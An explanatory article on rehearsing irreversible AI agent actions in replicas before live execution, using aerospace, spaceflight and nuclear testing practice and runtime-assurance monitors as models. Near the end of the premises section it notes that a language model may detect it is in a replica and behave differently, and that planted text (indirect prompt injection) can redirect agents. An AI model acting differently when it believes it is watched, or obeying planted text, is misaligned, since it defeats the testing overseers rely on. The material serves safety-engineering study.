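# Rehearsing irreversible AI agent actions in a replica before live execution

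## What a rehearsal in a replica is meant to show

A rehearsal in a replica tests an action on a stand-in for the system that the action will affect. Someone watches what happens to the stand-in and then decides whether the action may go ahead on the real system. Engineers of aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear plants have for decades run automatic controllers against simulated machines before letting them touch real ones. Developers of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by using software tools, now face a similar problem. Their agents delete records, send payments and operate equipment, and some of those actions cannot be undone.

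The practice depends on inferring that an action will go well live because it went well in the replica. That inference is sound only under certain conditions, which are easier to meet for an autopilot than for a language model.

### Plant, controller and feedback loop

A car's cruise control has all the main parts of a feedback system. The driver sets a speed, say 65 miles per hour. A speedometer measures the actual speed, a small computer works out how far to open the throttle, and the engine drives the car. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, call the car body the process and the engine the actuator, the device that can influence the controlled quantity. The process and actuator together make up the plant. The computer is the controller. When the car climbs a hill, the measured speed falls and the controller opens the throttle further.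 This is a feedback loop because the controller's output changes the speed, which changes the controller's next output. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, describe the loop as a cycle of sensing, computation and actuation.

"Plant" can mean any real system that something acts on, such as an aircraft, a reactor or a company's live database, so the same diagram also fits an AI agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. In the diagram, the model takes the place of the controller, and the tools take the place of the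 sensors and actuators. One tool may run a search and return rows of data, while another deletes rows or submits a payment. The plant is whatever the tools read or change, such as live accounts, stored data or machinery.

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete inactive customer accounts. The agent calls a search tool, excludes accounts with unpaid invoices from the results, and sends delete commands for the rest. The database returns a confirmation after each deletion, which is feedback in the same sense as a speedometer reading.

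The two controllers differ in where their behaviour comes from. In the textbook example, the cruise controller sets the throttle angle, in degrees, to ten times the gap between the desired and actual speed. It is an engineered controller because people wrote that rule to a specification and can freeze it before use. A learned agent, such as a language model with tools or a neural network that steers a robot, chooses actions in a way that comes from training. Nobody can write down a similar rule to explain why the model left out the accounts with unpaid invoices, or promise that it will leave them out next time.

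### Why the live system is no place for a first try

An action is irreversible if the actor cannot fully undo its effects with the authority and records it has. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. An action that fails any of these counts as irreversible here, although the paper grades recoverability more finely.

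An agent may be unable to undo an action for different reasons. It cannot restore a deleted file that has no backup, because no record of the contents remains. After revoking a colleague's access, it may know what the old permissions were but lack the authority to grant them again. Once a customer has read an email the agent sent, deleting the stored copy does not undo that.

Testing normally works because the tester can discard the result and try again. An engineer who sees a cruise control overshoot on an empty road can slow down and adjust the setting before the next trial. With an irreversible action, the first trial on the live system is the action itself, so its result comes too late to prevent damage or inform the decision to act. The tester also can't return to the starting point and run the action again, which rules out comparing two versions of it or learning how often it fails.

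A replica lets the agent take the action somewhere other than the live system. It may be a simulator, a restored copy of a database, or a bench on which the real control computer runs against a simulated machine. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin more specifically, as a virtual representation that, among other properties, "is dynamically updated with data from its physical twin". A pump simulator might represent any pump of a given model, whereas a digital twin uses sensor readings from one particular pump to follow it as it wears.

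The National Academies also treat the flow from the virtual model back to the physical system as central to a digital twin, and note that it can be fully automatic. That return path is a hazard for rehearsal, because a command tried in the twin could pass straight through to the plant and be executed live.

A replica should be what the National Academies call "fit for purpose," meaning its detail should suit the decision at hand. For example, a copy of the customer database without a payment system may be good enough for rehearsing a deletion but useless for rehearsing a refund.

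### Qualifying a controller, or trying one operation

People use "rehearsal" for two activities with different purposes. One is qualification, which means testing whether a controller behaves acceptably across the whole range of situations it may meet in service. For example, an aircraft maker runs an autopilot through simulated landings in many winds and then relies on it flight after flight. The result describes the controller and stays useful as long as the controller, the aircraft and the way airlines use them stay the same.

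The other activity is trying a particular operation just before doing it, to answer a narrower question, such as whether a deletion will do what its author intends given the current state of the database. Several recent designs for AI agents work this way. In one arrangement from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) executes the proposed action in a copy of the current state, and the live environment changes only if the outcome passes safety checks. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for agents that defend computer networks, first sends each proposed containment command through a digital twin of the current network to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only active DNS server, which the other machines need to look up addresses.

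*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a lighter version, in which a model predicts the page that would follow before a web agent clicks "Purchase". If the predicted page shows an unintended charge, the agent revises its plan. This needs no copy of the shop, but it depends on how accurately the model predicts the shop's behavior. Running the action in a real copy gives an observed result instead of a prediction, but the copy has to be built first.

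Qualifying an agent requires testing it under many conditions, most of which won't arise on any given day. A trial of a single operation has to cover only one, provided the replica is up to date. But its result becomes outdated as soon as someone edits the database, and it provides almost no evidence about the agent's next action. So an agent that has passed a broad qualification may still have good reason to try its riskiest operations in a replica one at a time.

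### Rehearsing the plan, or rehearsing the agent

Another distinction, independent of the last one, probably matters more for learned agents. In a plan rehearsal, the operator tries a fixed sequence of actions in the replica and then executes the same sequence live. For instance, the agent might produce a file of 400 delete commands. The operator runs the file against a copy of the database, inspects the result, and then runs the same file against the live database without further input from the model.

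In an agent rehearsal, the operator gives the agent the task in the replica and lets it act freely. If the result looks right, the operator gives it the same task on the live system, where the agent chooses every step afresh.

*Lumen-bench* (2026) illustrates how fixed actions can be tried, though it tests them after the fact rather than before live execution. Its sandbox replays tool calls that models made earlier, with their stored arguments, against a representative state, without querying the model again. One reason to do this is that a call can look harmful but have no effect. For example, filtering job candidates by a field that no record contains would not change anyone's prospects. Replay shows the effects of the recorded calls, but not which calls the model would make if asked again.

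A plan rehearsal requires the actions to be fixed, including their arguments. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code determines the path, from agents, which direct their own process. Even a workflow may not meet this requirement, because it can call a language model at each step, and the model may fill in a different customer number or amount on each run.

Control theory gives some reason to doubt that a fixed plan is the safer choice. A fixed plan is open-loop control, meaning that the actions do not depend on how the controlled system responds. Franklin and colleagues give a cruise-control example in which a car gains 10 miles per hour for each degree of throttle. Suppose that car is the replica and the real car gains only 9. A fixed setting of 6.5 degrees produces 65 miles per hour in the replica and 58.5 on the road, so the replica's full error carries over into the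 result. The error has little effect on the feedback controller described above, which settles at about 64.4 in the replica and 64.3 on the road.

An agent that reads replies and adjusts can tolerate some differences between the replica and the live system. If somebody has renamed a table since the rehearsal, the agent can look for the new name, whereas a fixed script would stop or, worse, carry on with its remaining steps. But feedback corrects an error only after it has appeared, and an agent that learns from a confirmation message that it has deleted the wrong accounts can't undo the deletion. Adjusting therefore helps with the steps that lead up to an irreversible action but does little for the action itself. It also allows the agent to take live steps that nobody saw in the replica.

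### The three premises

An operator rehearses *a*, which may be a list of commands or an agent, in the replica under conditions *c*. The rehearsal shows that the replica responded acceptably. The operator wants to know whether the plant will also respond acceptably when *a′* runs live under conditions *c′*. Inferring this from the rehearsal requires three premises, and the accounts example shows how each can fail while the other two hold.

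1. The replica responds as the plant would, at least in the respects that matter for the decision. *In the replica, deleting a customer removes one row. In the live database, a rule that the copy lacks also deletes the customer's invoices.*

2. What runs live is what was rehearsed: *a′* is the same as *a*. *In the replica, the agent takes "inactive" to mean no login for three years. Given the same instruction live, it writes a new search and takes the word to mean one year.*

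3. The rehearsed conditions include the live ones: *c′* is among the conditions *c*. *The operator rehearses on Sunday's copy, when nobody is logged in. On Monday a customer on the list is halfway through reopening an account.*

If a premise is false, the rehearsal no longer gives the operator a reason to expect the live action to succeed, and the operator is back to trusting the agent unaided. The action could still go well, because the one-year search might happen to pick out the right accounts.

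Spaceflight engineers have slogans for much of this. Gill, Gurecki and colleagues set out the practice for NASA's Artemis lunar programme in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*. "Test like you fly" means reproducing the mission's conditions and operations in the test, which covers the first and third premises. "Test what you fly" means testing hardware and software that match what will fly, which covers the second. A complete match is rarely possible on the ground, so Gill and colleagues propose requiring a written exception for every gap between test and flight, and an assessment of how that gap could affect the crew and the mission.

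In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) name six kinds of assumption needed to get from a sandbox result to a claim about deployment. Fidelity corresponds to the first premise here and coverage to the third, while transfer, the step from the tested scenarios to the target setting, draws on both. Observability is the assumption that the monitors saw everything that happened, without which a rehearsal may only appear to have gone well. Containment concerns harm during the trial, and governance concerns who reviews the evidence. Singh and colleagues also warn that repeatable results don't show that a replica matches the real system, since it can give the same wrong answer every time.

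Engineers can usually secure the second premise for an engineered controller by freezing the software. They load the version they tested into the machine, where the same inputs in the same internal state produce the same outputs. Freezing a learned agent achieves less, because the model commonly picks its words partly at random, and a small change in what it has read can lead it to a different action. The first premise is also weaker for such an agent, because it chooses its own steps and can reach parts of the plant that the replica's builders left out. The third is weaker because the live conditions include every text the agent might read, even text an attacker has planted to redirect it, which NIST lists as indirect prompt injection. A replica also cannot reproduce one live condition, that the surroundings are real. A cruise controller has no input for that, but a language model may detect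 the difference and behave accordingly.

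## How aerospace engineers test a controller before flight

Aerospace engineers test a new flight controller in stages. They begin with everything simulated, then replace the simulated parts one by one with real ones until a real aircraft is flying. Each replacement removes one way the replica could differ from the real system. It also makes the tests slower, more expensive and more dangerous, so engineers try to catch every fault at the earliest stage that can reveal it.

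### The testing ladder

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated | Faults it can first reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; the controller is a diagram | Controller, computer, aircraft and air | A control rule that does not work; requirements that conflict |
| Software-in-the-loop | The controller's code | Flight computer, aircraft and air | Coding errors; numbers too large for their storage |
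| Processor-in-the-loop | The code, on the type of processor that will fly | Wiring, sensors, aircraft and air | Differences in arithmetic; too little memory; slow code |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | The complete control computer and its connectors | Sensor signals, aircraft and air | Wrong connections; late responses; mishandled sensor failures |
| Full-vehicle rig | Most of the aircraft's own systems | Motion through the air | Systems that work alone but interfere with each other |
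| Flight test | The whole aircraft, in the air | Nothing, or only a target | Errors in the predicted aerodynamics; vibration; poor handling |

In model-in-the-loop testing, engineers usually draw the controller in a program such as Simulink, where blocks stand for calculations, and connect it to a simulated aircraft. *Streamlined Airborne Software Development for Large UAVs* (2025) describes a team that tests single functions first, then larger assemblies, and finally a model of the entire aircraft, using much the same method at each stage but testing against broader requirements. The reliability of the results depends on how accurately the simulation represents the aircraft, and NASA has a separate standard for deciding how far to trust a model.

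Software-in-the-loop testing replaces the diagram with working code on an ordinary computer. The code can fail even if the diagram worked. For example, a signed 16-bit integer holds values only up to 32,767, so code that stores altitude in feet in one can turn 40,000 feet into −25,536.

In processor-in-the-loop testing, engineers run the code on the kind of chip that will fly. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes this step for VISORS, a mission with two cooperating spacecraft. The team ran the flight software on two 32-bit processors similar to the flight computer's, while a laptop simulated the mission and relayed messages between them. The setup worked on the first attempt, within a day, and the team could compare its results with runs done entirely in software. When hardware testing finds a defect that the simulation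 missed, the paper recommends also improving the simulation so that it doesn't miss the next defect of the same kind.

Projects differ in how they name and order the stages. The plan in *Overview of Guidance, Navigation and Control System of the TeamIndus lunar lander* (2019) puts processor-in-the-loop simulation last and uses it for full mission rehearsals, with flight-like hardware, the ground software and the people who will run the mission. Readers therefore learn more from a list of what was real in a stage than from the stage's name.

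### A hardware-in-the-loop bench, step by step

On a HIL bench, the real control computer runs exactly as it would in the aircraft, but its wires lead to a simulator. Take an invented example with simple numbers, in which a controller uses an electric motor to turn a tail fin. Its rule is to command a motor speed, in degrees per second, of 50 times the gap between the desired and measured angle. The fin is at 0 degrees and the desired angle is 4. The bench repeats this cycle every 10 milliseconds:

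1. The plant model, a set of equations for the motor and fin, gives the current fin angle as 0 degrees.
2. The bench turns that angle into the voltage that the real sensor would produce. If the sensor gives 2.5 volts at zero and 0.1 volts more per degree, the bench puts 2.5 volts on the wire.
3. The control computer reads the voltage, finds a gap of 4 degrees and commands 200 degrees per second.
4. The bench reads that command from the motor wires and passes it to the plant model.
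5. The plant model advances by its fixed time step of 10 milliseconds. At 200 degrees per second the fin turns 2 degrees, so the next sensor voltage is 2.7.

In the next cycle the gap is 2 degrees, the command is 100 degrees per second, and the fin reaches 3 degrees. It then reaches 3.5 degrees, then 3.75. The fin closes half the remaining gap in each cycle and never overshoots.

If every command arrives 10 milliseconds late, the fin moves at a speed the computer chose for an earlier angle, so it overshoots to 5 degrees before settling at 4. If the commands are 30 milliseconds late, the fin swings to 9 degrees, back to −2 and then to about 11, with each swing larger than the one before. The delay alone has made the same control rule unstable. A desktop simulation that pauses until the controller responds would hide this fault, because no command would arrive late in simulated time.

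The bench must therefore run in real time too. If the plant model takes 40 milliseconds to calculate a 10-millisecond step, a sound controller can appear to fail. Delays of about ten microseconds in the bench's operating system are reasonable, and would be a thousandth of that step.

A bench also lets engineers insert faults that would be dangerous on a real machine. Suppose they freeze the sensor voltage at 2.5 volts. The computer keeps reading 0 degrees and commanding 200 degrees per second, while the simulated fin turns another 2 degrees every step. The engineers might require the controller to cut the motor's power within 50 milliseconds of such a failure, by which time the fin has turned 10 degrees. The test passes if the bench records the power going off within that time. The engineers set this criterion before the run, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether the fin's movement was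 acceptable.

*A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) describes a process that follows aircraft software standards and keeps that connection between requirement and result. Engineers link each test case to a requirement, run it in model-in-the-loop simulation, and then run the same case on the HIL bench. The two results should match if the software correctly implements the model. A mismatch suggests a problem in the code, the computer or the connections. Matching results don't rule out a mistake in the requirement, since both tests use it.

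### From the ground rig to flight

For aircraft meant for mass production, engineers often build an "iron bird", a metal frame that carries versions of the aircraft's subsystems so engineers can test them together. NASA's X-59, an experimental jet for quiet supersonic flight, is the only one of its kind, so its engineers used the aircraft itself and called the test an "aluminum bird".

In ground tests described by NASA, engineers left the engine off and connected the aircraft to a computer that sent it simulated altitudes, speeds and temperatures. When the pilot moved the stick, the flight computer moved the real control surfaces. The engineers also introduced failures to see whether the aircraft compensated and whether the pilot could recover. They found software that needed changing. The pilots mostly knew what would happen in each test and had helped plan it, which made the aircraft's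 responses easier to study but made the tests weaker evidence of how a pilot would handle a surprise.

A rig on the ground cannot reproduce the forces of moving air, so flight testers start in a small part of the aircraft's envelope (the range of speeds, altitudes and other conditions in which it can fly) and gradually test more of it. NASA's X-59 first flew in October 2025. By late May 2026, it had reached 43,000 feet and Mach 0.95, just below the speed of sound, and the team reviewed its progress before going supersonic (NASA, 2026). On 5 June, it reached a top speed of about Mach 1.1 (Wall, 2026, *Going supersonic! NASA's X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for the 1st time*). A week later, it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Aviation Week, 2026, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*).

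The flights include manoeuvres designed for measurement. One that NASA describes deliberately vibrates the aircraft's structure to check its margin against flutter, a vibration that can grow until it breaks a wing. Where the measurements agree with the predictions, engineers can extend the domain of validation, the range of conditions in which they have found that the replica matches the real aircraft. Gradual expansion works because a pilot can usually slow down when a measurement looks wrong.

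### Rehearsing one set of commands

The ladder qualifies a controller for a whole range of flights. Spacecraft operators also rehearse individual operations, because they are too far away to correct a command as it runs. A signal can take about twenty minutes to reach a rover on Mars, so the rover may already be stuck by the time an operator learns that it is sliding.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used such a rehearsal in December 2025 for the first AI-planned drives on another planet. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how its language model, Claude, studied overhead images and wrote a chain of waypoints for the Perseverance rover in the rover's command language. JPL engineers ran the commands through their everyday simulation to check the rover's expected positions and look for hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves and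 made small changes. For example, ground-level images gave them a clearer view than Claude had of a narrow corridor between sand ripples, and they divided the route more finely there.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls the simulator a digital twin and reports that engineers verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

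This was a plan rehearsal. Claude might have written a different route if asked again, but that didn't matter once the engineers had a fixed file to test, edit and send. During the live drive, the rover's own navigation system, which JPL already knows, can steer around obstacles between waypoints, and the language model is not involved. The two drives are good evidence that the procedure can work, but they don't show how often it would catch a bad route.

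Operators can also rehearse on a physical copy. In December 2016 a faulty motor stopped the Curiosity rover from using its drill normally, and JPL engineers spent months developing a way to drill with the bit permanently extended. The new method used a force sensor in the arm to keep the bit from jamming. JPL's *Curiosity Tests a New Way to Drill on Mars* (2018) reports that the corresponding sensor on the rover's near-exact replica on Earth had stopped working before the rover's launch. Nobody had needed it until the drill failed, but the new method depended on it, so the engineers replaced it to make the replica match the rover.

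The first hole on Mars, in February 2018, was only about a centimetre deep. It confirmed that the drilling motion worked, but the engineers didn't know whether rock powder would fall from the bit as it had on Earth, where the gravity and atmosphere are different. In May the rover drilled about five centimetres and captured a sample. JPL's *Drilling Success* (2018) describes engineers taking data from each test back to the replica to refine the method. They could use live attempts to improve later rehearsals because a shallow hole did no lasting damage to the rover.

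The New Horizons probe shows how even a long rehearsal can miss problems that arise while preparing for an operation. Its team tested the spacecraft's special mode for the 2015 Pluto flyby several times, including in a nine-day rehearsal in 2013, SpaceNews reported. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the closest approach, the main computer became overloaded and the probe entered safe mode, in which it stops its scientific work and signals Earth for help. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports that the computer was writing the flyby commands to memory while also compressing old data. These tasks overlapped during preparation, although the flyby plan itself did not combine them. The team recovered the probe in time and lost 30 lower-priority observations. A rehearsal should therefore include loading the commands for the operation, along with whatever else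 the system will be doing at that time.

### Boeing Starliner, December 2019

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first orbital test flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. It separated from its Atlas V rocket on target but then failed to perform the engine burn that should have put it into a stable orbit.

Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft*, explain that the software timed this burn with a clock that was supposed to start at lift-off. Starliner copied its time from the rocket, but according to NASA, a coding error made it do so before the last phase of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time. The clock was wrong by about 11 hours, so the software calculated that the time for the burn had already passed. Each automatic sequence behaved as expected for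 the time it received. Other parts of the software had cross-checks that might have caught such an error, but this part had none.

Flight controllers in Houston sent a manual burn command. Radio link problems kept them from fully coordinating the burn with the capsule's orientation, and the thrusters used extra propellant. Starliner reached a safe orbit but no longer had enough propellant to visit the station. It landed about 49 hours after launch.

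After the timer failed, engineers searched the software for other errors while Starliner was still in orbit. They found one that could have made the service module fly into the crew capsule after the two separated before re-entry. The service module has its own thrusters, and the propulsion controller needs a map that matches thrusters and valves to their names in the software. It needs one map for the joined spacecraft and another for the service module alone. SpaceNews reported that the interface documents included only the first, so the controller would have had the wrong map after separation. Boeing sent corrected software about three hours before landing.

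Boeing had tested the software extensively, but its tests had gaps. For the launch phase, the company sent flight computers to the laboratory of United Launch Alliance, the rocket's maker, for a joint test that ended when the simulated capsule separated from the rocket. Aerospace America quotes Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, as acknowledging that a run through the first burn would have exposed the error. Weitering reports in *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* that Boeing stopped there because a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and the team thought it more logical to test the mission in shorter pieces.

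The timer error arose in live conditions that the rehearsals did not include. In flight, the burn depended on a clock value left over from the countdown, but the joint test covered the countdown without the burn. A separate test of the burn has to start with some clock value. If the testers supply a correct one, the error does not appear, and each part can pass its test even though the whole mission would fail.

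The software test missed the valve-mapping error because a different premise failed, that the replica responds as the plant would. Engineers were using the real propulsion controller in a hot-fire test, in which they run the thrusters, so the software test used an emulator, a software stand-in that didn't reveal the missing map. This is a common danger with emulators. If their builders work from the same incomplete documents as the programmers, the emulator and the software can contain the same error and still work together.

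Boeing had also tested the software that contained these errors, so keeping the flight software identical to the tested software would not have prevented either of them. Dempsey and colleagues warn that keeping the two identical takes effort, because the software in a training simulator may lag behind the flight version and teams have to track the differences.

The team did learn useful things from the same simulator. In one practice landing, flight controllers disabled a step they knew would fail, not realising that later commands were waiting for it. Those commands ran immediately, and the team had to reverse part of the capsule's preparation for re-entry by hand.

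The joint NASA and Boeing review team first set out 61 actions to correct the code, strengthen engineering reviews, improve tests, and check software whenever hardware designs change. One action required emulators similar enough to the flight system to reveal problems. Boeing also audited about a million lines of code and decided to specify exactly which hardware had to be in the laboratory for each test. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) lists a final total of 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight.

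Boeing and NASA completed the first such rehearsal, which lasted five days, in spring 2021. SciTechDaily's *Boeing’s Starliner Completes Full Space Station Mission Simulation* (2021) describes a continuous run that began 26 hours before the simulated launch and continued through docking, a stay at the station, 32 hours of preparation for departure, and landing. Flight controllers used the real procedures, two astronauts followed the important events on crew displays, and the rocket's maker also took part. A continuous run is better at exposing errors like the timer error, because each phase has to start from the state the previous one left. It helps less with errors like the missing valve map, because finding those depends on how closely the laboratory's equipment matches the spacecraft's.

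### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The controllers described so far follow rules that people wrote, but the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter jet, has carried controllers that learned to fly in simulation. DARPA, the US defence research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme with simulated dogfights. In one contest, an agent beat a human pilot in all five rounds. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the agent's developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, so the victory was poor evidence that it should fly a real aircraft.

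Developers loaded their agents into the X-62A in early December 2022 and flew them over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that the agents came from four companies. The team made 21 test flights between then and September 2023. DefenseScoop (2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

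In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, continued with offensive ones, and then flew the aircraft nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Two human pilots remained aboard the X-62A for safety (Defense One, 2024). The team increased the difficulty of the encounters gradually, much as an ordinary flight test increases speed or altitude.

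The controller changed more often than in an ordinary flight test, however. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes engineers updating the software overnight and flying the new version the next morning. A good flight was therefore not direct evidence about the next day's version. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the aircraft's safety trip system let the team change an agent and fly it again within hours without raising new airworthiness problems. The case for each flight's safety thus rested heavily on the safety system and the pilots, because these stayed in place while the agents changed.

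The programme's manager told Defense One that the purpose of the flights was to establish "a pathway to demonstrate that we can safely test these AI agents". The flights support that claim better than the U.S. Air Force's broader claim that they prove aerospace can use non-deterministic AI safely. Twenty-one flights are far too few to show a very low failure rate, and they provide little evidence of what the agents would have done without the safety system and pilots.

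*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A had not yet handled. An agent that performs well when given the target's exact position in simulation can perform badly when that position is noisy or missing, so a change of sensor needs its own test even if the aircraft stays the same.

The programme has since begun to fill some of these gaps. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin, which builds agents for the aircraft, announced flights in which an agent performed missile-evasion manoeuvres, according to Army Recognition. In April the X-62A flew with an infrared sensor that supplied live data to an agent. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights. Integration and ground testing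 took three months.

Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel test that month put another company's agent on the aircraft and tried improved safety rules, which stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. The intercepts are stronger evidence than simulated targets would give, but they took place in arranged tests, not in combat.

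Agents still train mainly in simulation. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) argues that what an agent learns transfers better to a real aircraft when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones. An official quoted by AFRL said it was critical to fly the agents after simulator training to check how live flight differs from the simulator.

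### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance protects a plant while an untrusted controller operates it. In a common design, the Simplex architecture, an independent monitor tracks the plant and switches control to a simpler, trusted controller when the plant is about to cross a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the untrusted controller can be a neural network, complex software or even a human pilot. The monitor needs information only about where the plant is heading, not about how that controller makes decisions.

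The fallback can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two don't need to provide the same functions. A fallback for a dogfighting agent, for example, could level the wings and climb. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the Boeing 777, which runs a complex main controller alongside a secondary one based on the older 747's control rules. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

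The difficult part is deciding when the monitor should switch to the fallback. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 5,000 feet and is descending at 200 feet per second. The fallback can pull up with an upward acceleration of 64 feet per second squared, so it needs about 313 feet to stop the descent. If the monitor and controls take 0.6 seconds to respond, the aircraft loses another 120 feet, so the monitor must switch at or above about 5,433 feet. At twice the descent rate, the aircraft needs 1,490 feet to respond and stop descending. A fixed switching altitude would therefore trigger the fallback too late in a steep dive or needlessly early in a gentle one.

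*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that each plant needs its own switching rule. That rule depends on a model of the plant. If the real aircraft can manage only 48 feet per second squared, the pull-up at 200 feet per second takes about 417 feet, and a monitor that switches at 5,433 feet will let the aircraft drop about 104 feet below its limit. An overly optimistic replica can therefore cause both the controller and the safety system guarding against it to fail.

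Engineers normally prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe, which is difficult if it is a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made during operation. In its F-16 case study, neural networks controlled groups of aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Such a proof covers the property the monitor checks and the aircraft model it uses. It doesn't establish that the agent will complete its mission or choose a sensible target.

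Runtime assurance suits flight because an aircraft heading for the ground first passes through states from which the fallback controller can still recover it. A delete command or payment may have no such states, so the monitor has to approve or block it before it reaches the live system.

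## How nuclear plants test control and protection systems in stages

Engineers must test a nuclear plant's control system and protection system before the reactor runs. The control system continuously keeps power, temperature and pressure near their chosen values. The protection system rarely acts, but if a measurement passes a limit, it trips the reactor (drops control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction) and activates the pumps and valves that deal with the fault.

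A nuclear plant's protection system can go months without having to act, whereas an airline learns something about an autopilot on every flight. Nobody can cause real accidents to test the protection system, so most of the evidence about whether it works has to come from simulated ones.

Starting a reactor also changes the plant irreversibly. Before startup, workers can open almost any part of the plant and repair any faults they find. Once the reactor has run at power, its fuel and the equipment around it are highly radioactive. Engineers therefore do as much testing as they can before startup, and operators raise the power slowly afterward.

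### From the factory to full power

The supplier begins with a factory acceptance test. Engineers connect the finished electronics to equipment that imitates the plant's sensors, much as on an aerospace HIL bench, and check that the outputs match the written requirements. They also test the physical cabinets. *Integration and factory acceptance testing of the primary protection system* (Delava and Van Tiggelen, 1992) describes tests of heating and radio interference for Sizewell B, a British plant then under construction.

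The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) inspects this stage because its results form part of the safety case, the documented argument that the plant will be safe. ONR's *Inspection of factory acceptance testing of the protection system* (2021) covers an early check on the arrangements for Hinkley Point C, another British plant. In March 2024, inspectors looked at functional testing at the supplier's test bay in Erlangen, Germany. ONR (2024) described software version V2 as effectively the one that would go to the site.

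However, V2 may not be the last version. In *Hinkley Point nearing a milestone in verification and validation of safety I&C*, an engineer at CORYS, the simulation company that helped test the plant's controls, explains that the specifications can change right up to reactor start-up. Even a new circuit board or cable can affect the system.

After delivery, engineers repeat selected tests in a site acceptance test to show that transport did no damage and that the real cables run to the right terminals. Burnelis (2026) recalls in *NN Asks* that in older plants this meant disconnecting wires, injecting signals and adjusting dials by hand. A digital system makes nearly all the plant's data available at once, so engineers have to work out which of it matters.

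Preoperational tests follow, in which pumps run and valves move but the reactor contains no fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out what it considers acceptable in *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). Construction should be complete enough that the remaining work could not affect the results. If a builder modifies a system after it has passed, someone must test it again. Engineers should simulate equipment failures. They should also run tests long enough for temperatures and pressures to settle, because some parts fail only after they have been working for a while. Each written procedure needs an acceptance criterion that allows for uncertainty in the accident calculations.

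Before fuel loading, people designated by the operator review the test results, and any test that missed its criterion leads to a repair and usually a retest. Past projects have typically allowed at least nine months for preoperational tests and three for the start-up tests that follow. A minister told Parliament that the regulator's inspectors would not permit fuel loading at Sizewell B until they had approved the safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard, 1990).

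Workers then load the fuel, and operators bring the reactor to criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. At first they keep the power very low, so the core produces little heat while physicists compare its measured behaviour with predictions. Power ascension begins only when the measurements meet their criteria.

For pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, the NRC recommends hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent of full power. At each one, the operators stop raising power while the test team reviews the results, including any instability, unexpected behaviour in the core, and radiation doses. Designated people must approve the results before the operators raise power again. The tests should also be ordered so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

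Some tests can only happen at this stage. For example, until the reactor is making a lot of steam, engineers can't check how the main steam valves close at high flow or fully test how the plant responds when its turbine suddenly loses its whole electrical load. These are first trials on the live plant, and the earlier stages are meant to ensure that everything needed to survive a bad result already works.

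Power ascension also tests the replica, since one of the NRC's stated aims is to validate the analytical models of the plant. Suppose the model predicts that the coolant will warm by 8°C as it passes through the core at 25 percent power, and therefore by 32°C at full power, but the measured rise at 25 percent is 9°C. That is safe, but the same proportion gives 36°C at full power. If the limit is 35°C, the plant would cross it at about 97 percent power. Reviewers would miss this problem if they checked only whether the current readings were safe. If they also compared the readings with the prediction, they could start looking for the cause at 25 percent power, long before the plant reached the limit.

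### Simulators that copy one control room

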